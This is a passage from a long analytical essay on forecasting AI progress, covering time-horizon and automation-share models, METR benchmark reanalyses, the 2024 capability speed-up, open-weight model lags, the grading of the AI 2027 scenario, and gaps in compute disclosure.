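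All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because of this, since he guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts. The same few people chose the parameters, every version uses the same projections of compute and staff, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before he set his own values. The developers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

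In August, the developers made two technical changes that show how feedback complicates an anchor. First, they recalibrated the horizon curve, which they had originally calibrated as if AI had contributed nothing to recent progress. If AI has been speeding up research, effective compute has grown faster than they assumed, and each doubling of the horizon has needed more of it. The old calibration therefore put the automated coder too early. Second, they added the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before better algorithms have any effect, which is a lag in the sense of the alignment equation. This slowed forecast progress after that milestone.

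The August forecasts also make clear, as the earlier ones did not, that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. A deliberate slowdown would therefore not in itself show that the requirement was wrong.

### Anchoring on the share of research already automated

Kwa had dropped the time horizon altogether six months earlier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes his alternative, which has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. He anchors it on the share of AI R&D that AI can already do. The share, f, depends on effective compute:

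f = σ(v · (ln(C · S) − ln E))

C is compute, S is the multiplier for better algorithms, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The automation speed v sets how steeply the share of tasks AI can do rises. Raising that share from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

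Algorithms improve according to a second equation, in which L is the number of human researchers:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so as fewer of those tasks remain, more people work on each one. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

#### Working out the offset

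The first equation gives the distance to the half-automation point directly. Solving it for E gives

ln E − ln(C · S) = (1/v) · ln((1 − f) / f)

Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If f is already 50%, AI has reached the halfway point and the right-hand side is zero for any v. If f is 25%, the last factor is ln 3, or 1.10. Multiplying it by 1/v gives 1.6 to 4.6 in natural logarithms, which is 0.7 to 2.0 OOM.

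He assumes that algorithms improve by 5x a year and compute grows by 2.6x a year, so effective compute grows by 13x, or 1.11 orders of magnitude (OOM), a year. The halfway point is therefore between zero and 1.8 years after January 2026. With middle values (f = 37.5% and 1/v = 2.85), it is 0.63 OOM, or about seven months, away.

This is the requirement gap again, but it is much smaller than the 12 OOM that separated the models of 2020 from AGI in Alexander's account, mainly because the target is close. Reaching 99% automation requires another ln 99 (4.6) times 1/v beyond the halfway point, or between 3.0 and 8.4 OOM. With the middle values, 99% automation is 6.3 OOM above the January 2026 level. At constant growth of 13x a year, AI would get there in autumn 2031.

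The median date in Kwa's simulations is in 2032, which he puts late in the year in his introduction but mid-year in his list of results. The dates are later than they would be at constant growth because algorithmic improvements get harder to find and compute growth slows after 2029, and together these outweigh the help from AI. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

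#### What the result depends on

Kwa deliberately chose several assumptions that delay automation. In his model, AI never does all of the research, people can't compensate for a task AI can't do by doing more of a different task, and capability growth doesn't accelerate on its own. The way he combines labour and compute makes the automation date earlier, but he thinks this has little effect.

The forecast is most sensitive to β and 1/v. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036. Kwa says only high values of both would push it past 2036. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems stronger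 than his evidence allows. He describes the parameter values as educated guesses, spent about 15 hours on the project, and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. Testing the model on older data probably isn't feasible, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

He thinks uplift studies could estimate f and v much more precisely than anyone can estimate the difficulty factor. In his model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so a share of 25% corresponds to 1.33x and 50% to 2x. Two such studies a year apart would give v. Suppose the share rose from 20% to 37.5% while effective compute grew 13x. Then 1/v would be 2.9, and at constant growth, 99% automation would be 5.8 years away.

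But if the first study had been slightly wrong and the share had started at 30%, 1/v would be 7.6 and the wait would be over 15 years. The two starting shares correspond to uplifts of 1.25x and 1.43x. No study so far is precise enough to tell those apart, since METR's own result and Anthropic's survey differ by a factor of more than three. Kwa has removed the most arbitrary parameter in the AI Futures Model, but the steepness of the automation curve now plays a similar role. The advantage is that researchers can measure this steepness well before AI reaches 99%.

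### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results to test how much they show about the shape of the curve. METR fits a horizon for each model and then fits a line through the horizons. The reanalysis instead estimates everything together, using a method from educational testing that treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that rises with the time people need for it but also varies between tasks of the same length.

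The author then let ability change with release date in four ways. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve gives superexponential growth, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Their forecasts for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals, were:

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
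| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Each forecast's interval assumes that its curve shape is correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which shape to use. The intervals are also too narrow because the author treated the human times as exact.

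The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, as the curve in the AI Futures Model does when d is below 1. The estimate of that date didn't move from the prior, so the data don't identify the date by Dawid's definition.

The fitted power law bent upwards, which counts against slower-than-exponential growth, at least for that kind of curve. Kwa commented that METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that he expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole record best. The author refitted the curves to all the data and still found little difference between them. But no single smooth curve fitted well around the 2024 speed-up, and the author hadn't tried a line with a break there.

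### The dispute over 80% horizons

The AI Futures Model bases its requirement on 80% horizons, which are harder to measure than 50% horizons. The term has two meanings in the reanalysis. A typical 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. A marginal 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes.

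The author originally argued that METR reports roughly the typical value and so overstates what models can do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and METR's value should be closer to the marginal one. For the latest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, between the typical value of about 110 minutes and the marginal value of about 5 minutes.

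Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. But his own similar Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent leading models that were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suspected the difference came from the human times. For some tasks, METR has only an estimate of how long a person would need, because nobody has completed them. Barry says only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured times. The reanalysis treats errors in the estimates as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, while Barry handled tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times.

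The author withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the typical value but didn't accept that it gives the marginal one, and concluded that 80% horizons depend mostly on the analyst's prior. Kwa's note on limitations also warns that because METR fits only two parameters per model, better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

For forecasts, the definition matters less than a factor of 26 might suggest. It shifts the whole curve down without changing its shape:

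| Shape | One month, typical | One month, marginal | 125 years, typical | 125 years, marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | February 2029 | October 2030 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | September 2030 | September 2031 |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |

With the linear shape, the marginal definition delays both milestones by 20 months. It changes the level by a factor of 26, which is 4.7 doublings, and each doubling takes 4.3 months in the linear fit. On the accelerating curves, later doublings take less time, so the same change delays the milestones by about a year.

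### Undetermined shape and undetermined offset

Several forecasts can fit the past when either the offset or the shape of the curve is unknown, but the two unknowns lead to different kinds of error. Forecasts that make up for a longer lag with a higher level match exactly until compute growth changes. After a single change, they end up a fixed distance apart.

Time-horizon curves of different shapes differ even in the past, but they look alike there only because the scatter between models hides the difference. They diverge even if compute keeps growing at its old rate, and the gap widens further into the future.

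A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic curve that bends upward, and a forecaster fits a straight line to models spread evenly over T years. If the line fits the curve with a root-mean-square error of r OOM, it will be about 29 · r OOM too low T years after the record ends. With a two-year record and an r of 0.1 OOM, the forecast for two years after the record ends is too low by 2.9 OOM, a factor of about 800.

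Detecting the bend in the first two years takes about (2.8 · s / r)² models, at the same standard of proof as the earlier test for a lag. If the scatter s is 0.3 OOM, that is 71 models. But the average miss r grows with the square of the length of the record, so after four years it would be 0.4, and about five models would be enough. A longer record can therefore identify the shape, which is practically unidentifiable in the terms used earlier, but not the offset, which is structurally unidentifiable.

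Even if the curve clearly bent, its cause would be uncertain. In the AI Futures Model, horizons can accelerate because each successive doubling needs less effective compute, or because AI has begun to speed up research and effective compute is growing faster. A third possible cause of the acceleration since 2024 is the rapid and probably temporary scale-up of reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation because scores on other benchmarks also began rising faster at the same time, and nobody expects those scores to become infinite. Distinguishing between the three causes would require a measure of effective compute that isn't derived from capability scores.

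METR may also stop measuring horizons before forecasters can tell whether growth is still exponential or has become faster than exponential. METR trusts its current tasks only up to horizons of 16 hours, and a horizon of 125 working years is 14 doublings longer. Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have almost entirely stopped measuring horizons by 2027.

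## Estimating lags: the 2024 speed-up, open-weight models and AI 2027

Forecasters can estimate the lag between compute and capability by dating a change in compute growth and the matching change in capability growth. Capability growth sped up in 2024 on both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. But the estimated dates of the speed-up on the two measures are six months apart, and it isn't clear which input sped up first.

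### Dating the speed-up

Epoch AI took the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on release. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI calls a 90% acceleration. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

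Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both, by odds of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, two lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

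This is fairly good evidence that growth sped up, but much weaker evidence of when. The 90% interval for the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024, a span of 17 months, which is almost three times the gap between April and October.

The gap could also come from the method. Because the two lines have to meet, they can't represent a sudden jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting models with and without the reasoning step. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, and it was steeper by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet therefore tends to put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September:

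break date = date of jump − size of jump / (new slope − old slope)

A bigger jump gives an earlier break date, and the jump was much bigger on the ECI than on METR's older set of tasks. On the ECI, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in June, or about a year's growth on the non-reasoning line. On METR's tasks, o1-preview's horizon was 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same event in September could therefore produce a break in April on the ECI and in October on METR's measure.

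A forecaster needs the lag in the alignment equation, which runs from an input to capability. Both series measure capability, so a six-month gap between them, even if real, would only show that one test responded later than the other.

The speed-up may have been gradual, without a sharp break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated this. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, on METR's horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, but several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure. If growth sped up gradually, a forecaster has no single date to match with a change in compute.

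### Looking for the same break in compute

In 2024, Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth of training compute, using data up to May of that year. For notable models, it found no alternative that was reliably better than steady exponential growth. But it couldn't rule out an acceleration, because a curve with a change in slope beat steady growth in 42% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for growth after such a change ran from 3.9x to over 100,000x a year, so the data gave almost no information about a recent acceleration. Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of a break, which made a change in the last few months of the data hard to find.

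Later estimates for the models that METR tested give no sign of a speed-up in compute. The horizons below are again from METR's older tasks, as listed by Epoch AI:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% horizon (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 56 |
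| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold while training compute only tripled, growing 1.6x a year. GPT-5's compute is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, but even the upper end gives 2.6x a year, well below the trend of 5x a year for frontier language models. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5, but its horizon was shorter, at 110 minutes.

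The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also gives a best guess that, by early 2026, no training run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. That conflicts with the central estimate for Grok 4 unless GPT-4.5 used about as much compute, and the forecasters describe their uncertainty as extremely wide. Still, neither source gives evidence of a jump in total training compute that could have caused the speed-up. Without such a jump, the 2024 break can't be used to estimate the lag between training compute and capability.

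### What sped up instead

Reinforcement learning is the leading candidate for the cause of the 2024 speed-up. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

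These gains make total training compute a poor reference. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on the ECI in May 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. If o1 took 10% (0.04 OOM) more training compute than GPT-4o, the slope b would be over 300 points per OOM, compared with 20 on the frontier trend. That is too steep to use for forecasting the effect of a larger pretraining run.

Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training then grew about 10x every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew 4x to 5x a year. Little of this growth shows up in total training compute. If reinforcement learning goes from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount, the total rises from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute, an increase of only 0.26 OOM. Plotted separately, reinforcement learning compute would show the sharp break that a forecaster needs to measure a lag. It would also need its own slope,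 because a FLOP spent on reasoning training has recently added more capability than one spent on pretraining.

Epoch AI leaves some relevant compute out of the total, such as the compute developers use to generate synthetic text. For Microsoft's phi-4, this came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget.

Another explanation is that models now use more compute while answering, called inference compute, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought. *METR Time Horizons* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that this has been the main cause of recent gains. The timing of the gains can't show how much inference compute and reinforcement learning each contributed because, as Epoch AI notes, developers increased both within the same few months. Running one model with different limits on its reasoning would isolate the effect of inference compute, but it wouldn't show how much the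 model had needed reinforcement learning to make use of the extra compute.

The speed-up may also partly reflect which skills the benchmarks test. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted those results best. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so Epoch AI's analysis could easily have missed a change.

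If reinforcement learning or inference raised capability broadly, the faster slope applies to most tasks for as long as that input keeps growing. But if developers mainly improved skills whose results are easy to check, a forecaster should use a slower slope for work such as management or law, even while the ECI keeps rising at its current rate.

### Has the speed-up ended?

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. A developer can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold without a much larger budget while it is a small share of the total, but once it is about as large as pretraining compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

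That point could come quickly. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining compute and grows at the rates above, it catches up with pretraining in four to seven months. It may already have caught up at xAI, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 assumes that reinforcement learning used 10% to 100% as much compute as pretraining.

A temporary speed-up would still leave the horizon permanently ahead of the old trend. Over two years, doubling every 3.5 months produces 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate of one every seven months. The horizon ends up about ten times longer than it would have been at the old rate, a lead of two years. If growth then returned to the old rate, the new line would run parallel to the old one, two years earlier. A forecaster who saw only the two parallel lines could mistake the shift for a shorter lag.

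The ECI showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's record scores rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 155.1 in December 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, or 15.0 points a year. If growth had fallen back to 8.3 points a year at the start of 2026, the trend would have stood at about 159.4 by then. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score, 159.3 to 165.8, just includes that value, so that score alone can't rule out a slowdown. But GPT-5.5 Pro had also scored well above the slower trend in April.

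No later model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, when the data end. That 12-week wait isn't unusual, since about 15 weeks passed between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data also end too early to show whether a slowdown begins in late 2026 or 2027, which the prediction allows.

METR's results are harder to interpret. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had already slowed. In his reading, it hardly moved for a while after GPT-4, rose fast as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope from a higher level after o3. A temporary speed-up would produce this pattern. But the 50% horizon showed no such slowdown, although the two had previously risen together.

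If reinforcement learning already accounts for a large share of compute at the leading laboratories, the steady rise of the ECI counts against the idea that reinforcement learning's rapid growth alone sustained the faster pace. AI assistance in research could have begun to help sustain it. If the share is still small, the steady rise is what the prediction implies.

### Inference capacity as a reference series

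A forecaster who thinks inference drives capability could tie the forecast to the compute available for running models. Increasing the compute per answer has no lag, since a model that reasons for longer can score higher the same day. Total inference capacity affects capability more slowly. It limits how much reasoning a company can offer all its users, and the company also needs it for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts during training.

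Revenue is a rough proxy for how much companies can spend on inference. According to Todd, revenue at the frontier companies he tracks grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in the part of 2026 he covers. If the companies spent a constant share of revenue on inference, and chips delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year, inference capacity would have grown at annual rates of 4.8x, 7.0x and 11.9x over those periods.

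Unlike training compute, revenue does start growing faster, but only after 2024, which is too late to have caused the break in capability. Revenue also rises because models improve, so it may follow capability instead of driving it.

Part of the acceleration comes from adding two companies together. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. If the two started with equal revenue and grew at steady rates of 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue would grow 6.8x in the first year and 8.3x in the second. Combined growth would speed up because Anthropic would make up more of the total, even though neither company's own growth rate had changed. Forecasters looking for breaks in inference capacity should therefore examine each company separately.

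Inference capacity also can't grow at these rates for long, because chip sales are growing only 2.5x a year. If inference has been driving capability, that limit would eventually slow progress, and the timing of the slowdown would test this explanation better than the 2024 break does.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between open-weight and closed models is easier to measure. Epoch AI first estimated it at three months on average, with a gap of about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, it estimates a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

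This lag is identifiable because both groups have scores on the same scale, which Epoch AI can extend to new models even when older tests have become too easy. The forecaster needs no level or slope and can simply ask when a closed model first reached the open model's score. For an open model with score S, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates

lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the earliest date on which a proprietary model scored at least S. Applying the formula to Epoch AI's September 2026 data gives:

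| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | First closed model to match it | Lag (months) | Points behind the best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

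These lags are somewhat longer than Epoch AI's average, and each is sensitive to error in a single score. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag would be 7.1 months at the low end and 2.8 months at the high end, even if the closed models' scores were exact.

The choice of scale matters about as much. yaroslavvb finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. On the ECI, GLM-5.2's lag is twice as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, close to the 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. A shared scale makes it possible to measure the lag, but the result applies only to the skills that scale tests.

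Epoch AI's two averages, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, also seem inconsistent. Closed models gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points should correspond to almost seven months. Part of the difference may come from measuring the lag at each open model's own score, where the lag is shortest. Kimi K3 raised the open-weight record from 152.0 to 157.3. It was 4.4 months behind closed models at 157.3, but closed models had passed 153 in November 2025, almost eight months before any open model in the table did. Averaging the lag over all the scores between 152.0 and 157.3 would therefore give more than 4.4 months.

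Even on a shared scale, a forecaster can't tell whether the lag in months or the gap in points will stay constant. Suppose closed models slowed from 14 points a year to 6. If open models stayed four months behind, the gap would shrink to 2 points. If they stayed 8 points behind, the lag would grow to 16 months. The two assumptions describe similar gaps today but very different ones after a slowdown. This is the earlier ambiguity between lag and level, except that the forecaster now knows the current distance.

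The lag in capability is also much shorter than the lag in compute. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's. Kimi K2.5 was therefore at least 34 months behind the closed frontier in training compute, but 5.7 months behind on the ECI. Its developer, Moonshot, could draw on almost three more years of published methods and train on text written by better models. A policymaker who assumed that open-weight developers had to match the original compute to reach a capability would expect them to reach it far too late.

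### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives another kind of reference series: a dated forecast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events and expressed the result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a value / time the world takes to reach it

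As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching that figure by October, so the actual pace was about a third of the scenario's. For a test score, the forecaster can divide actual progress by predicted progress instead. The scenario has the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, which gives a pace of 0.19.

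Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and compute grew mostly as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error.

The forecasters averaged the results within categories and then across them, which gave an overall pace of about 65%, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on the method. Without the categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, so they didn't want accurate compute forecasts to dominate the grade.

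#### A slower pace or a fixed delay

The scenario depicts a takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, during 2027. The forecasters calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes progress will stay slower than in the scenario. The 65% grade could also mean that the world is following the scenario at full speed, a few months late.

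By the end of 2025, nine months had passed since publication. At 65% pace, the world had covered 5.9 months of the scenario and was 3.1 months behind. A fixed delay of 3.1 months would have earned the same grade on that date. The forecasts then separate:

| Point in the scenario | Scenario date | With a fixed delay | At 65% pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position reached by the end of 2025 | Late September 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2025 |
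| Takeoff begins | January 2027 | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| Takeoff ends | End of 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The two assumptions give start dates for the takeoff that are eight months apart and end dates that are more than 14 months apart. The takeoff lasts one year with a fixed delay and about a year and a half at the slower pace.

The grade for AI's effect on research speed shows how an error in the starting estimate can make progress look slow. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR's study, which found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools, hadn't come out yet. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The grade therefore showed almost no progress, although the forecasters believe that AI's help increased significantly during the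 year. Correcting the starting estimate would give a faster pace and a longer initial delay.

It takes grades from more than one date to tell a slower pace from a fixed delay. At the end of 2026, the world would be where the scenario was in late May 2026 if progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, and where it was in late September if the delay were fixed. With the time horizon doubling every four months, that difference is about one doubling, whereas METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, from 5 to 66 hours, spans almost four. The forecasters doubt that the evidence at the end of 2026 will settle whether takeoff begins in 2027.

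They also adjust the 65% pace for slower growth in compute and staff, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. His forecast starts about two years later than the scenario but keeps roughly the same speed of takeoff, so it is closer to a delay than to a slower pace.

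## When the reference figures are missing

To fit capability against compute, a forecaster needs systems that have a figure for both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found very few. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, but the records couldn't support the forecast, so he audited them instead. His preprint covers 62 systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026:

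| Figures available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute and METR 50% horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| METR 50% horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon.

Costa chose the systems himself, partly because they had the records his forecast needed, so these counts don't describe all models. The forum post that plotted horizons against compute included Qwen2 72B and DeepSeek's R1, both open-weight, so at least a few models outside his sample have both a horizon and a compute figure. Still, the pattern isn't surprising, because companies that keep their models closed often keep their training details secret too, and METR concentrates on frontier models, most of which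 are closed. METR also has limited capacity, so it measures some models late and skips others.

The missing horizons would be easier to fill in than the missing compute, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of these models repeatedly. Adding ten such models would raise the number of joint observations from 7 to 17. They would mainly help estimate the slope b, since the level offset may differ for closed developers with unpublished methods.

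### Why the gaps bias a fit

If compute figures were missing at random, a forecaster would lose only precision. With seven closed systems instead of 27, the standard error of the slope would be about twice as large, but the estimate would be no more likely to be too high than too low. If developers withheld compute only for their largest runs, the slope estimate would also be unbiased, as long as the true relation is a straight line.

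The estimated slope becomes biased when disclosure depends on how well a model performs for its compute. Suppose developers with unusually good methods stop publishing compute figures because the figures would reveal how efficient they are. The true slope is 1, the scatter is 0.3 OOM, and every developer publishes at first. Two years later, compute is 1.4 OOM higher, and only models below the line still have published figures. Those models are on average 0.24 OOM below the line, so the measured gain in horizon is 1.16 OOM for 1.4 OOM of compute, a slope of 0.83.

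Collecting more systems under the same disclosure habits would narrow the interval around 0.83 instead of 1. A forecaster waiting for another 1.5 OOM of horizon would expect it to take 1.8 OOM of compute and, at 0.7 OOM a year, would predict a date five months too late. If developers published mainly when they were proud of their efficiency, the predicted date would be too early. Costa argues that disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is closed, so a forecaster can't assume the gaps are random. He doesn't estimate the direction of the bias, because that would require the missing figures.

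The gaps also leave any fit out of date, because without closed releases from 2026 it describes the relation between compute and horizon only through 2025. If reinforcement learning or AI-assisted research has since changed how much capability an OOM of training compute brings, a fit to the seven older systems won't reflect the change. Costa draws a line through those systems, but only to describe the data.

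### A capability scale that changes

A model's horizon depends on the tasks METR uses, and METR changed them in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so its suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. To compare horizons from the two suites, a forecaster needs a link between them:

log(new horizon) = α + β · log(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves growth rates unchanged. Costa fitted this equation to seven models and got a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold difference between two models' horizons becomes 16-fold on the new suite.

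The doubling time on the new scale is the old one divided by β, estimated at 1.206, so switching suites makes AI progress appear faster even though no model has improved. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing by β gives 137 days, and the ends of β's interval give 119 and 162. METR's own figure for the new suite is 131 days, from a slightly different set of models.

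Switching from the old suite's values to the new ones can change a forecast date considerably. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon reaches a working month in March 2028 with the old values and in September 2027 with the new ones. Most of this gap would disappear if the forecaster also converted the target. With Costa's slope, a working month on the old scale corresponds to roughly three on the new one, so keeping the target at one month makes it easier to reach.

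The evidence that the scale is stretched is thinner than Costa's interval suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons on both suites for seven models:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, later version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
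| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A line through these values has a slope of 1.26. Costa's slope may be lower because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so correcting it compressed the new scale a little.

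Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to 1.03, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. Costa checked his result by dropping one system at a time, which gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. That check can't measure how much the slope depends on GPT-4 if both versions are in the sample, because at least one of them always remains.

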